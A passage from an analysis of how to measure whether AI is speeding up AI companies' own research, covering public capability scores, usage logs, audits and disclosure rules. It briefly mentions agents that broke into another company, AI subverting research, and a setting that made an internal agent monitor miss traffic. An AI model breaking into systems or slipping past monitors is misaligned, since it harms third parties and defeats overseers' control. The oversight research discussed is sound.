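To estimate AI's share of the acceleration, an evaluator has to separate out the contributions of human researchers and training compute, as METR (2026) explained in July. Lorica reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's records, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

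If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate, and AI would be multiplying that by 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6. METR gave neither the 1.9 nor the 80% as a precise figure, so 1.6 could be far off.

Capability scores necessarily lag behind the research, as METR also noted. Usage data arrives sooner but shows less.

There is less data on Google DeepMind. Apart from the task data in Naam's comparison, the main figure comes from Alphabet's statement, cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. This covers all of Google, where most programmers do not do AI research. Even within one research team, a 50% share could mean that people write half as much code as before and the total is unchanged, in which case the team has saved time. It could also mean that people write as much as before and AI has doubled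 the total, in which case the team may have saved none.

### Fourteen things to measure

To do this systematically, a company could start with the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026. They judged how feasible each metric would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be. They expect companies to collect most of them, but suggest that outsiders could estimate headcount and computing use from public sources and design surveys and time-tracking software. The table extends this division between companies and outsiders to the other metrics, based on the data each one needs.

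| Who could collect it | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with model access | Scores on tests of AI research skill | High | Low |
| Outsiders with model access | Trials comparing people, AI and joint teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Outsiders with model access | Tests for behaviour the developer did not intend | High | Low to moderate |
| Outsiders roughly, the company exactly | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
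| Outsiders roughly, the company exactly | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Outsiders roughly, the company exactly | How computing power divides among activities | Moderate to high | High |
| The company, with outside surveys or software | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| The company, with outside surveys or software | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
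| The company, with outside surveys or software | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| The company | How often its safeguards catch an AI told to subvert research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| The company | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| The company | Real incidents of AI subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
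| The company | Computing costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| The company | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Several of these are about whether people still control the research, not how fast it goes. For realized speedup, the most useful are probably time allocation, the division of computing power and the yearly gain in efficiency. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift in researchers' time from doing the work to directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation. Software could record this shift by classifying what is on researchers' screens, but that would raise privacy concerns and miss time spent thinking away from the computer.

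Records of computing power use can distinguish automation from ordinary growth. Northgate will use more computing power as it gains customers. If its internal agents' use grows faster than its customers' use, the company is probably automating more of its own work. But this is one of the most sensitive metrics, because it would show competitors how large Northgate's resources are and how it uses them. Staff surveys are easy to run and reveal little to competitors, but people may overestimate how much a new tool helps, or stop noticing the help once they are used to it.

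Spending is the simplest measure to calculate, but it can mislead. If Northgate spends $500 million a year on researchers and $1.5 billion on computing for research, computing makes up 75% of the total. If it then spends another $1.5 billion on one training run, the share rises to 86%, even though AI does no more of the researchers' work than before. Headcount is also ambiguous. A company might need fewer researchers once AI does much of the work, but until AI can do all of it, each researcher may become more valuable and the company may hire more.

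Chan and colleagues also warn that progress may be far from proportional to automation. AI could take over almost everything and still barely change the pace if one human task holds up the rest. The formula from the first calculation shows how suddenly the pace could rise. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, research goes ten times as fast. At 95%, it goes 20 times as fast, so a five-point rise in the automation metric would double the pace of research.

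### How usage figures can mislead

A success rate can rise because the agents improve or because people give them different tasks. Suppose Northgate's agents do only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs and inference code, and all year succeed at OpenAI's November rates of 79% and 25%. In January, monitoring makes up 20% of their tasks and the overall success rate is 36%. By August it makes up 60%, and the overall rate is 57%. Monitoring did grow notably at OpenAI between January and August. OpenAI's breakdown by task length accounts for a shift towards shorter tasks, but not for a shift towards easier types of task of the same length. Success rates can also rise because researchers learn which jobs an agent can handle and stop giving it the others.

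Logs can also be incomplete. OpenAI says its figures cover most agent use, but not all, because its tools change quickly. If Northgate's logs missed a popular tool in January but included it by August, recorded use would rise even if actual use hadn't changed. OpenAI's success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 have no clear outcome, the success rate is 57% without the unclear tasks, but the true rate could be between 40% and 70%.

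Definitions can change between reports. OpenAI's September figures counted tasks as successes even if a person had stepped in, while the 46% in November counted only tasks that agents completed without help. Comparing the two would make the agents look worse than they are. Spending by the median researcher rose from $600 to $2,400 between the reports, which could mean four times as much use, a switch to more expensive models, or both. "Researcher" can also be misleading, since OpenAI uses it for anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

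Even the choice of average matters. In mid-August, a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were using at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, so the mean must have been at least $940. A company that reported the median in one quarter and the mean in the next could report an increase of more than half even if usage had not changed.

Some errors arise after publication, when others describe what a company reported. Kahn's article also said that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding troubleshooting sessions, but OpenAI had reported this about only one team.

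A company that sells AI has a reason to make its own use of AI sound impressive. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay aimed at businesses, as an example of how more capable models make more work worth doing. But Chan and colleagues note that companies might also understate automation because they fear government intervention. Individual researchers might play down AI's part in an important decision to protect their reputations. A company near one of its own triggers has another reason to understate automation.

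An outsider therefore can't correct the figures by assuming they are always wrong in the same direction. By the two calculations above, Northgate could truthfully tell customers that AI does 60% of its research work ten times as fast, and tell a regulator that its overall progress is well short of double the normal rate.

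## How much realized speedup can be inferred from public information?

Anthropic is a good case for testing the claim that only a developer can know how much its research has sped up, because an estimate based on the company's records can be compared with what public data would have shown. METR saw those records and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Informed outsiders had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

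### Scores of released models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and by 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2025) gave a rate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024. Its 90% confidence interval was 13 to 18, so the industry's growth rate is known to within about a sixth in either direction.

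In the same data, Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The table shows what an outsider would have calculated after each of five later releases. The calculations start from Sonnet 4.5 because METR dates the acceleration from October 2025. The last score comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, and the others come from Epoch's September data.

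| Latest model | Released | ECI | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 24.4 | 1.9 |

By November, public scores gave the same multiple that METR got from 11 weeks inside the company. The match is partly luck. The true multiple could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.4 if the errors in the scores are independent and the error in Fable 5.2's score is about as large as the error in Fable 5's. The calculation also depends on a starting date that METR supplied.

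An outsider who did the calculation in May would have concluded that little had changed, even though Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than its public models but not on general release. Anthropic published an index score for it, but the score is not on Epoch's scale because Anthropic used internal benchmarks as well as public ones. The public scores did not reflect the improvement until Fable 5 came out in June.

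Internal models are not always so far ahead of public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and finds two unreleased models only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace. It also finds that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the chart quite well. A jump and a steeper slope can produce the same score today but imply very different scores a year from now.

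Epoch's September trend for the whole industry predicted a record of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction band from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of that band, about five months ahead of the trend. If the old trend still held, about one record model in 20 would score that high. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index, so scores from before and after the change may not be exactly comparable. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which has better-justified uncertainty estimates.

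Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures and checked which best predicted the following six months. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics scores, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

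Epoch AI also found this acceleration late, using data through December 2025 to date it to April 2024, 20 months earlier. Its analysis found that progress sped up by 90% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but by 40% on METR's time horizons, where the acceleration began six months later. An outsider's answer to whether the rate of progress has doubled can therefore depend on which index they choose.

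### Time horizons and algorithmic efficiency

The trend in time horizons is steep and fairly well measured. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1, though it warns that its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human task times as exactly known. If the pace doubled, horizons would double every 2.15 months, well outside that interval. But the same analysis finds that the data fit several trajectories, so a gradual acceleration could go unnoticed for some time.

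A sudden speedup in AI progress would take a few months to show in METR's time-horizon estimates because their margins of error are wide. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With errors of that size, a new model's estimated horizon has to be about 2.3 times the trend value before its whole interval is above the trend. If the pace of progress doubled, horizons would take five months to get that far above the trend.

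The measurements can also arrive late or change later. METR sometimes takes a while to test a new model and skips some altogether. In early 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had made the trend look steeper than it was. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at the current rate, but had less effect on older ones.

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three to measure. Its doubling time is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a given performance to halve. Critics of OpenAI's Critical level cite a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for this doubling time. These figures agree with a 2024 Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which gave a central estimate of about eight months and a rounded interval of 5 to 14 months.

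Suppose the pace doubled, cutting the doubling time from eight months to four. Four months is just outside the old interval, but the new estimate would have its own error. If that error were proportionally as large, the new interval would run from 2.2 to 7.1 months and overlap the old one. A measured doubling of the pace would therefore be compatible with any true change from 0.9 to 4.5 times, including no speedup. The true speedup would have to be about 3.2 times to give an 80% chance of a statistically clear result.

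A fivefold speedup would stand out. A doubling of the overall rate of progress might too, because algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast if compute grew at its usual rate. But these calculations assume that the new estimate is as precise as one based on more than a decade of models, and a year of releases cannot provide that precision. The study also measured only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

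### What companies leave in public view

Release dates are easy to collect but a poor guide to progress. The gaps between Anthropic's Opus releases from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 were 73, 70, 42 and 57 days, and the gains on Epoch's index were 5.0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points. Someone who only counted releases would have treated the one-point step as equal to the five-point step. In its April report, Epoch repeated its analysis with scores interpolated day by day, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

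Revenue shows a stronger acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But combined growth can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share increases. For example, if one company starts with revenue of $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second.

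Computing capacity matters more for research. Bogaart and colleagues report that the industry's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth at a constant rate does not explain a change in the pace of progress, since the earlier pace also depended on growing compute. But outsiders cannot tell from the industry total whether one company's share suddenly rose, or how that company divided its chips between customers and research. On that division, Chan and colleagues cite an outside estimate, by You (2025) for Epoch AI, that most of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget went to research and development.

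Chan and colleagues also consider headcount a feasible starting point for third parties. Job advertisements and staff profiles on professional networks give a rough number, but they don't show which staff do research or how good they are. Suppose an outsider estimates that Northgate has between 400 and 900 researchers. That range is too wide to show whether Northgate's staff grew by 30% or 60% last year, but narrow enough to rule out ninefold growth.

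Companies also choose to publish some evidence, such as Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. One METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, thinks this implies a researcher speedup above 2, but METR says that others there disagree.

### Developers with and without AI

Productivity trials outside the companies measure AI's effect directly, but not on the companies' own staff. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut their time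 by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

That result is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are many generations old. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (a speedup of about 1.2x), with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

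METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, partly because developers who disliked working without AI withheld tasks or didn't take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. And some participants ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task. Researchers at METR have since explored other methods, and METR (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

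Many claims about speedup inside AI companies come from staff, who can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The developers in the first trial believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. METR later surveyed workers, who estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier finding.

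Dividing every self-report by 1.5 would be a mistake, because nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same as the tools have changed, and it may differ between someone fixing bugs and someone directing 20 agents. If the error were constant, changes in self-reports would be more reliable than their levels, and the survey would show a rise of about half in a year. But that comparison is also weak, because respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory.

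The details of a survey also matter. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, complains that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold productivity gain from an unreleased model while publishing almost nothing about how it had asked the survey question. Redwood considered the claim almost the only direct public evidence of acceleration at the time.

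Results from open-source developers could understate the speedup at a company like Anthropic. Its staff have better models, cheaper tokens and tools built around their work, and much of their code is new, while the trial's developers knew their old projects too well to need much help. But the results could also overstate how much research speeds up, because a researcher who codes twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment.

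### Why did progress speed up?

An outsider who has measured a doubling still has to work out whether AI, more compute, more staff or better human ideas caused it. More staff is the easiest cause to rule out. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, and compute for experiments stays on its usual path, research labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.

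Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and so takes more and more labour to sustain. The higher estimate roughly agrees with informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain, though both numbers are very uncertain. No company could hire four to nine times its usual number of researchers without outsiders noticing, so even a headcount estimate that is off by half can rule out hiring as the main cause.

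Compute is harder to rule out, because a company can move chips from customers to experiments without any outward sign. In Cotra's model, tripling compute for experiments would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but it had access to the company's records.

Better ideas are the hardest source of speedup to detect from public information. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain Anthropic's acceleration without help from AI agents. Public scores show that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and took the lead. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's trend was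 unchanged in 2024 and roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why this should not be the same one-off change, reaching Anthropic later.

If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI and Anthropic should each have accelerated once. If agents are the cause, OpenAI should have accelerated a second time, because its researchers also use them heavily. Public scores don't settle this, because OpenAI's apparent speedup depends on whether the calculation ends in April or July 2026. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by 21 points a year from then until GPT-5.5 Pro set a new record in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol did not beat that record in July, so extending the second period to July lowers its rate to 15 points a year.

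An outsider would need perhaps another year of scores to tell the explanations apart. A new training method should make the trend line steeper but still straight, while AI that improves its own successors could make it keep bending upwards. METR tentatively thinks AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the evidence behind this view, so readers cannot use that estimate to test nostalgebraist's argument.

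### How large a speedup could outsiders detect, and how soon?

Epoch's prediction band gives a rough answer for pace alone. Suppose the whole industry's pace changed suddenly in June 2026, when the data behind Epoch's trend end. The band's upper edge was then about five points above the trend, and the gap grows by about 2.6 points a year because forecasts become less certain. The table shows how long it would be before a typical record-setting model scored above the band.

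| True pace, as a multiple of the old trend | Time until a typical record is above the band |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | More than 20 years |
| 1.5 | 13 months |
| 2 | 5 months |
| 3 | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 5 weeks |

Fitting a new trend through several models could reveal a speedup of 1.2 sooner than this, but separating it from noise would still take years of releases. For larger speedups, the table's estimates are optimistic because they assume that companies release record-setting models as soon as they have them and that Epoch scores them immediately. Half of all records would also be below the typical score, so a cautious outsider would wait for a second record. Allowing for these delays, outsiders could probably detect a fivefold speedup within about three months and a doubling within six months to a year. They are unlikely to detect a speedup below 1.5 in time for a useful warning.

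Public scores can therefore be used to check whether OpenAI's models are improving five times as fast as in 2024, if OpenAI keeps releasing its best ones, but they are too imprecise to distinguish between 1.7 and 2.1 times Anthropic's old pace. They also don't show what caused a change in pace at either company.

These inferences all depend on what a company releases. If Northgate doubled its pace of research but kept its best models for its own researchers, its public scores would stop rising, and an outsider would conclude that its research had slowed down.

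## What would have to be disclosed for each trigger to be checkable?

To avoid that mistake, the outsider would have to know that Northgate Labs had a stronger model in-house. Checking either kind of trigger requires knowing this, but the other requirements differ. For a capability-based trigger, Northgate mostly has to give an evaluator the right model, at the right time and on fair terms. For a usage-based trigger, it has to hand over records, including some it must start keeping long before anyone asks for them.

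### What a capability-based trigger needs

An evaluator who wants to know what Northgate's best model could do for research needs:

- notice that the model exists, and of when staff will start using it
- access to the model before staff use it heavily
- enough computing budget, tools and technical help to bring out its full ability
- freedom to publish the result

If the trigger has a cost limit, the evaluator also needs Northgate's research payroll and the cost of running the model.

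Northgate has to decide which internal models call for notice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, bases the decision on risk. A model needs a report if it is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) bases the decision on use. It includes any model that does work such as AI research, testing other models or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. The use-based criterion suits research-automation triggers better, because a model that customers already have can still speed up research once staff rely on it.

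Outside evaluators can easily get notice of a model only after the company has started using it internally. Delaney and colleagues propose giving a company 14 days to update its report after a change that undermines its previous safety argument. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Under the 14-day rule, an evaluator might have heard about it on 10 March and finished two weeks of testing on 24 March, two weeks before the announcement but a month after internal use began.

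Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before it let staff use the model widely, so a check before internal use is workable. However, METR needs at least one to two weeks for its tests. Northgate could limit a new model to a small group until the evaluator had finished, which would delay heavy use by about two weeks.

The evaluator also has to trust that Northgate gives notice at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the events that should prompt a review are visible only inside the company. The main safeguard is compute accounting, tracking what a company's chips do closely enough to show that its reports omit no large training run. So even with a capability-based trigger, the evaluator needs company records to be sure of having the best model.

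For elicitation, Charnock and Williams's group propose that evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the company should give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. This standard doesn't become outdated when tools change. An evaluator who can watch staff at work is much more likely to notice if the official set-up guide leaves out the staff's best method.

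Evaluators had much narrower terms when they investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. But OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six when the evaluators needed to clarify questions and address gaps in their draft report, which a fixed list of tests and dates would have ruled out.

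Auditors with limited access to a model can sometimes make up for it with more computation. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors, varying their size, how many queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. When the task was to measure whether a simple model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the internals. But seeing the internals was decisive when a developer might have replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. For detecting lies by large language models, access to one internal layer was crucial, while more queries and a larger auditor helped modestly.

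None of these tasks measures research ability, so the results don't show how many tokens would replace a given amount of access in a capability test. They do suggest that extra testing is a better substitute for access when nobody is tampering with the evidence.

The last item on the list, freedom to publish, requires both a promise from the developer not to interfere and someone else to decide whether a redaction is justified. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments would let a developer redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator would control the text and say whether the redactions affect the conclusions. METR had a similar right at Anthropic in the autumn, but it did not prevent heavy redaction. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes independent mediation for disputes about access, and the same mediator could rule on redactions.

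### What a usage-based trigger needs

| Disclosure | What it should include | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics fixed in advance | Definitions, thresholds, time periods and the treatment of unclear cases | The company can pick whichever metric gives the answer it prefers |
| A baseline from before AI | Old time records, experiments per researcher, scores of earlier models | Nobody can say what research is twice as fast as |
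| Complete logs | All internal AI sessions, including failures and experimental tools | Missing sessions distort every figure |
| Staff and computing figures | Researchers by team, computing power by activity | Hiring or new chips look like a speedup from AI |
| An analysis of causes | Estimates, the data behind them and the best rival explanation | An auditor can confirm that research sped up, but not why |

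Fixing the metrics in advance matters because Northgate could otherwise choose among many after seeing the results. Suppose it tracks 14 unrelated metrics, and each has a 5% chance of jumping in a given quarter for no real reason. The chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or 51%. Northgate could show that metric to investors to impress them, or show a regulator one that didn't jump to reassure them. Real metrics tend to move together, so the true chance would be lower, but Northgate could still choose selectively. If its tools change so much that a metric needs a new definition, Northgate can report both versions for a few quarters so that an auditor can link the old figures to the new ones.

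The baseline is the most urgent item, because Northgate can't recreate old records after deleting them. It can keep them at little cost and without disclosing anything until an audit begins.

Staff and computing figures let an auditor separate some of the causes of an acceleration. Suppose Northgate's models improve 81-fold in a year instead of the usual ninefold. That is double the normal pace on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added. If training compute grew 4.5-fold instead of the usual threefold, algorithms must have improved 18-fold instead of threefold. On the same scale, the extra compute accounts for 18% of the acceleration and the better algorithms for 82%. But that 82% still combines AI's contribution with the effects of new staff and better human ideas.

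Several proposals from 2026 would provide part of this information. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants companies to break their progress down by source, such as pre-training, reinforcement learning, better data and better scaffolds. This would show which techniques produced the gains, but not whether people or AI came up with them. Delaney and colleagues would measure AI's role more directly by having companies compare the computing power spent on experiments that AI designed and coded with that spent on experiments by people. If AI's share rose before progress sped up, that would be useful evidence that AI caused the speedup, though not proof.

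Delaney and colleagues also want reports to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any omissions. For staff surveys, they would look at the wording, how the company chose respondents and how long people spent on each question. They would also ask whether "speedup" means each person works faster or the company has, in effect, gained extra workers. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees would have been much easier to interpret if these details had been public.

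In their April paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues ask what share of a company's internal AI use goes to internally deployed models, what tasks those models do, and whether they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. But the paper is mainly about safety, so its four priority disclosures would not show a realized speedup. They cover which worrying behaviours the company monitors, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards exist, and how much of the training pipeline experts review. Disclosing how internal models differ from public ones would help outsiders check a capability-based trigger.

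### What 400 sessions can show

Suppose Northgate reports, as OpenAI did for tasks of two to four hours, that its agents complete 46% of tasks without help. An auditor draws 400 sessions at random from Northgate's log and scores each one again. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{400}} \approx 0.049$$

or about five percentage points. If the auditor also gets 46%, the true rate for the whole log is probably between 41% and 51%. This rules out a rate of 23%, OpenAI's figure for March, but not a rate of 43%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 sessions.

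The auditor can learn more from the same 400 sessions by comparing its score for each session with Northgate's. If the auditor counts 14 of Northgate's successes as failures and six of its failures as successes, Northgate's scoring is too generous by eight sessions in 400, or two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The auditor should also check how long the tasks would have taken a person, because the 46% means much less if "two-hour" tasks take 40 minutes.

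These checks test only how the sessions in the log were scored. Suppose the log contains 10,000 sessions, but staff ran another 2,500 in an experimental tool that it doesn't cover, and only 20% of those succeeded. An auditor who rechecked every session in the log would still get a success rate of about 46%, when the true rate across all 12,500 sessions is about 41%.

To find sessions missing from the log, the auditor has to start from a different record, the list of jobs run on Northgate's computing clusters. The auditor could draw 400 agent sessions at random from that list and look for each one in the log. If all 400 are there, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log is missing fewer than about 0.75% of the sessions on the list. But the list could be incomplete too, so someone also has to compare it with the total capacity of Northgate's chips.

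Logs can have unintentional gaps. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on embedded assessments that changing one software setting made the system misclassify agent traffic and so fail to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The system was built for safety, but a similar labelling error would also make a count of AI use too low.

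Even a complete and perfectly scored log wouldn't show that research had sped up. Suppose successful sessions take no human time and people redo the failures from scratch. If the tasks that Northgate gives to agents used to take up 5% of its research time, a 46% success rate saves 2.3% of its research time, and the speedup is 1.02. If those tasks used to take up half of its research time, the speedup is 1.3. An auditor needs the old time records to tell which case applies, and the analysis of causes to determine how much the time saved sped up progress.

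### How much assurance is enough?

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels. The table adds what an auditor could check at each level for the two kinds of trigger.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Capability-based trigger | Usage-based trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests the model the company supplies | Takes the company's figures largely on trust |
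| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also checks that this is the model in use | Rechecks sampled sessions and reviews computing records |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Also looks for large undisclosed training runs | Compares the log with continuous accounts of computing power |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also looks for small hidden runs and deliberate deception | Also uses records that reveal tampering |

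*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, with interviews and computing records, came closest to level 2. According to the paper, levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, but level 3 might be ready by early 2027 if investment began soon.

An evaluator checking the capability-based trigger wants to know whether Northgate has a better model somewhere, while one checking the usage-based trigger wants to know whether AI use is missing from the log. Both need to know what Northgate's chips have been doing, and neither can find out reliably below level 3. At level 2, an auditor has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

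No level of assurance can establish how much AI sped up Northgate's progress. An auditor at level 4 could account for every hour of computing and still not know how fast Northgate would have progressed without AI.

A level-2 audit at $1 million would cost about as much as one Northgate researcher for a year, or 0.2% of the research payroll. Staff time and the risk of leaks are probably bigger burdens than the fee. If Northgate refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assume the worst about the missing evidence, as financial auditors sometimes do. Without such a rule, a company close to its threshold could do better by refusing access than granting it.

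### Who should see what

For each trigger, Northgate can publish some results without revealing how it speeds up research. These include whether it considers the trigger met, its estimate and range, the date, the estimation method and who checked the estimate. A competitor couldn't learn how to speed up research from an estimate such as "1.9, and probably between 1.5 and 2.8". That estimate is also much more informative than Anthropic's public wording in August, "not yet by a factor of 2".

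Auditors need the more sensitive material, such as session transcripts, payroll and the division of computing power. They can inspect it on company laptops in a secure room, without taking copies. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this to the "clean teams" that examine confidential records before a merger and take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. For information too sensitive even for that, the paper suggests that an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors only a summary.

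Some details should go only to a government. Delaney and colleagues would have companies describe their defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex, because a public description would help such employees get around them. They add that companies should consider what a misbehaving AI system could learn from a public report.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some metrics confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. The candidate metrics are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how computing power is divided, and computing's share of research spending. Totals would show the public whether the industry was automating its research, but a trigger applies to one company, so they are a poor way to check it. If Northgate's pace doubles while three rivals speed up by 10%, the average speedup is about 1.3,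 well below Northgate's 2.

Totals also protect secrets poorly when few companies report. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. A government could instead publish how many companies had passed a threshold. For example, reporting that one company out of four is above 2 would alert the public without naming Northgate, although its rivals might guess.

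Another option is to delay publication. In their paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first how an internal model relates to public ones, and publishing this later. They would also replace exact computing figures with shares or other summaries. Delay works well for product secrets, which lose value once the model is out, but less well for a trigger, because the public may learn about the acceleration only after the chance to respond has passed.

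### The developers' objections

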